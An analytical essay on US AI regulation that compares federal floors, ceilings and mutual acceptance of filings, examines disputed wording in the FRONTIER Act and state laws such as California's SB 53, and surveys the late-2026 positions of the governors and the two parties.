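Under a federal floor, nobody would depend on their own state's legislature for basic protection. Suppose a Texas laboratory trains a frontier model, uses it only in Texas and has no dealings with California, New York or Illinois. Today a court would probably excuse the laboratory from all three states' laws, but a federal floor would cover it. States could also respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress. Keith reported that Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, so that the federal law becomes a common standard in practice.

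However, a floor would not stop one state from setting the national rule. Let *f* be the number of audits a year that federal law requires and *s* the number that the strictest state requires. For a developer that sells everywhere and runs one safety programme, the number of audits it has to pass each year is:

- *s* with no federal law
- the larger of *f* and *s* under a federal floor
- *f* under a federal ceiling

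If Congress required at least one audit a year and Illinois raised its requirement to two, auditors would check OpenAI's safety programme twice a year, including the work that protects customers in Ohio. Ohio could not reduce the number to one. A federal floor would therefore close gaps in protection, but the strictest state would keep its current influence whenever it exceeded that floor.

The effect of a federal minimum standard that states may exceed would depend on what they add. Such a floor would probably protect a state rule on training data as readily as a state requirement for a second audit, since both could count as more protective.

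A federal law that let states go further would weaken Frazier's complaint that outsiders have no say, because Congress would have made that choice, much as it did for California's car emissions rules. But sparing a state law from preemption isn't quite the same as approving its effect on interstate commerce. Unless Congress explicitly approved that effect, a developer could still bring a *Pike* claim against a costly requirement that a state added.

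### Accepting another government's filing

Congress could instead leave the state laws in place and require each state to accept a report or audit that a developer had already submitted to another state, much as Ohio accepts a visitor's Californian driving licence.

Each of the state laws can let a developer meet at least some of its duties through a federal standard. Illinois requires that standard to include independent audits, as the FRONTIER Act does. If the Act became law without Section 9(b), a developer might be able to satisfy Illinois law with its federal audit, without Congress having to override state law.

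Requiring every state to accept a single filing would suit paperwork, since filing the same audit twice adds no protection. The choice of filing matters a great deal because it determines who sets the standard. If states had to accept a federal filing, Congress would in effect set it. If they had to accept the filing made in the developer's home state, California would set it for most of the leading developers, and a company could move its head office to a state with an easier standard.

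The table applies each design to Illinois's audits.

| Design | Illinois's audits | Spillover that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, no federal standard | Never begin | Risks from unregulated development |
| Three-year ban with federal duties | Illinois can't enforce them until the ban ends; federal audits every six months | State rules may return after three years |
| Federal ceiling | Federal law takes over almost the same duty | Lawsuits under general state laws, and possibly state release bans |
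| Federal floor | Survive where they are more protective | The strictest state can still set the national rule |
| Acceptance of federal filings | Survive, but a federal audit satisfies them | States can still impose duties that no federal filing covers |

### Disputes over the wording

Several of these outcomes depend on phrases that a court would have to interpret.

The June draft would have barred state laws on development but preserved state authority over activities "at or after" a model's deployment. A company publishes its SB 53 release report when it deploys a model, so California could have argued that it could still require the report. Whether a state could still require a 72-hour incident report might have depended on whether the incident involved a model already deployed or one still in development. The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this uncertainty by listing subjects instead of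 separating development from deployment.

The bill's reporting duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its ban on state incident-reporting rules refers to incidents involving any "AI model". The ban might therefore stop a state from requiring the maker of a small medical model to report safety failures, even though federal law would not require those reports either. The ban's heading mentions "frontier AI", so a judge might read it more narrowly.

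**"New" obligations.** Section 9(b) bars "new substantive obligations" without explaining what "new" means. If it means obligations that a state creates after the federal act, SB 53 survives, because California passed it in 2025. If it means obligations beyond those in the federal act, Illinois could keep an audit requirement that matched the federal one. Trahan's office evidently intended neither reading, since its summary names all three state laws. The ban on *enforcing* a law also makes most sense if it covers existing laws. But the summary isn't part of the statute, and California would have a strong incentive to argue that SB 53 survives.

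**Generally applicable laws.** Most preemption proposals spare laws that don't single out AI. In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, Bullock (2025) thought SB 53 would probably not count as generally applicable, but found very little agreement among experts about which laws do. His example of a hard case is Tennessee's ELVIS Act. The legislature plainly passed it because of AI, but it protects musicians from unauthorised copying of their voices by any technology.

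The FRONTIER Act spares laws that are generally applicable and "do not target artificial intelligence developers". California's suit against OpenAI and the advocacy groups' suit for a freeze on development both rely on such laws, so they would probably continue. A federal ceiling would then displace SB 53, but a San Francisco judge could still order changes to a model that people use in Ohio. Congress could prevent that only by also overriding generally applicable state laws, which even the White House has not requested.

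**"More protective" laws.** A federal floor requires someone to compare state law with federal law. This is easy when the only difference is a deadline, since California's 15 days is weaker than a federal 72 hours. It is harder if California keeps its 15 days but also requires reports of near misses that federal law doesn't cover. If a judge compared the two laws as a whole, California might lose its wider definition because its deadline was longer. If the judge compared them clause by clause, developers would have to combine the federal deadline with California's definition, and every other state could add its own clause.

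Developers could also dispute what counts as protection. A state might require a company to publish more detail about how it guards its model weights, and the company might argue that the detail would help thieves. Congress could leave such questions to judges, who would take years and might disagree with one another, or to the Commerce Department, whose leaders change with the president. An official who disliked state regulation could interpret "more protective" so narrowly that states could not exceed the federal minimum.

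### The governors and the two parties

On November 22, 2026, the National Governors Association published principles from a council led by two Democrats, Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Stein of North Carolina, and two Republicans, Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah. *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington would handle national and international risks from AI development, while states would govern how people and organisations use AI. The governors also want independent safety reviews of advanced models and mandatory reporting of serious incidents.

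This is close to Frazier's division of authority. The governors' position carries some weight because governors usually defend their states' powers, and these were offering to leave part of the field to the federal government. But they did not endorse a ceiling. They said they would judge any attempt to preempt state law by the association's existing principles on federalism, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) also describes the principles as a way to make state frameworks more consistent, which assumes that states will still have them.

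Four days earlier, Governor Newsom had taken an 85-page plan for California to Washington and offered it as "a template" for federal regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that the plan calls for wider disclosure of incidents in which a developer loses control of a model. The FRONTIER Act would stop California from adding that requirement, but the bill already includes a version of it.

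Neither party is united. Among Republicans, Trump and Obernolte want to limit state laws, but Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reported that Blackburn, whose amendment removed the moratorium, later led a bill that combined preemption with protections for children and creators. Her positions are compatible if she objected to a ban that offered nothing in return, and her 2025 vote shouldn't count as a vote for state control.

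Democrats are also divided over the June draft. Trahan, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia backed it, but the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix. The AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, criticised the draft's preemption clause, while two technology trade groups supported the draft.

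The November 2026 elections strengthened the supporters of a floor. From January, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Trahan might advance her new version without Obernolte, and it could pass the House without Republican votes if Democrats held together. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so she would need at least four Republicans there.

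She would also need President Trump's support, and he has asked for the opposite, a light national standard that forbids conflicting state laws. If every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override his veto. He might reject even the July version, because the FRONTIER Act would create a Commerce Department office with the power to write AI rules, and his March framework opposed creating a new federal body to do that.

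In an obvious bargain, Democrats would accept a ceiling on a few subjects and Republicans would accept audits, emergency powers and enforcement by state attorneys general. The July bill roughly followed these terms. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, said at a Washington panel on December 1 that "preemption for its own sake" wasn't the objective and that the industry wanted a harmonised national approach, according to Keith. But CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the July bill, as Broadband Breakfast noted. A floor would also give the industry less of what it wants.

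Obernolte said on November 22 that Congress could still pass a package before the end of the year. That looked optimistic, because the House had not voted on any of it, and bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January. At the December panel, neither Butler nor Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, expected a comprehensive AI law within a year.

A stalemate in Congress would favour the states, because SB 53 would stay in force, New York's and Illinois's laws would take effect on schedule, and other legislatures could add to them. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, along with the attorney general's office in Ohio.
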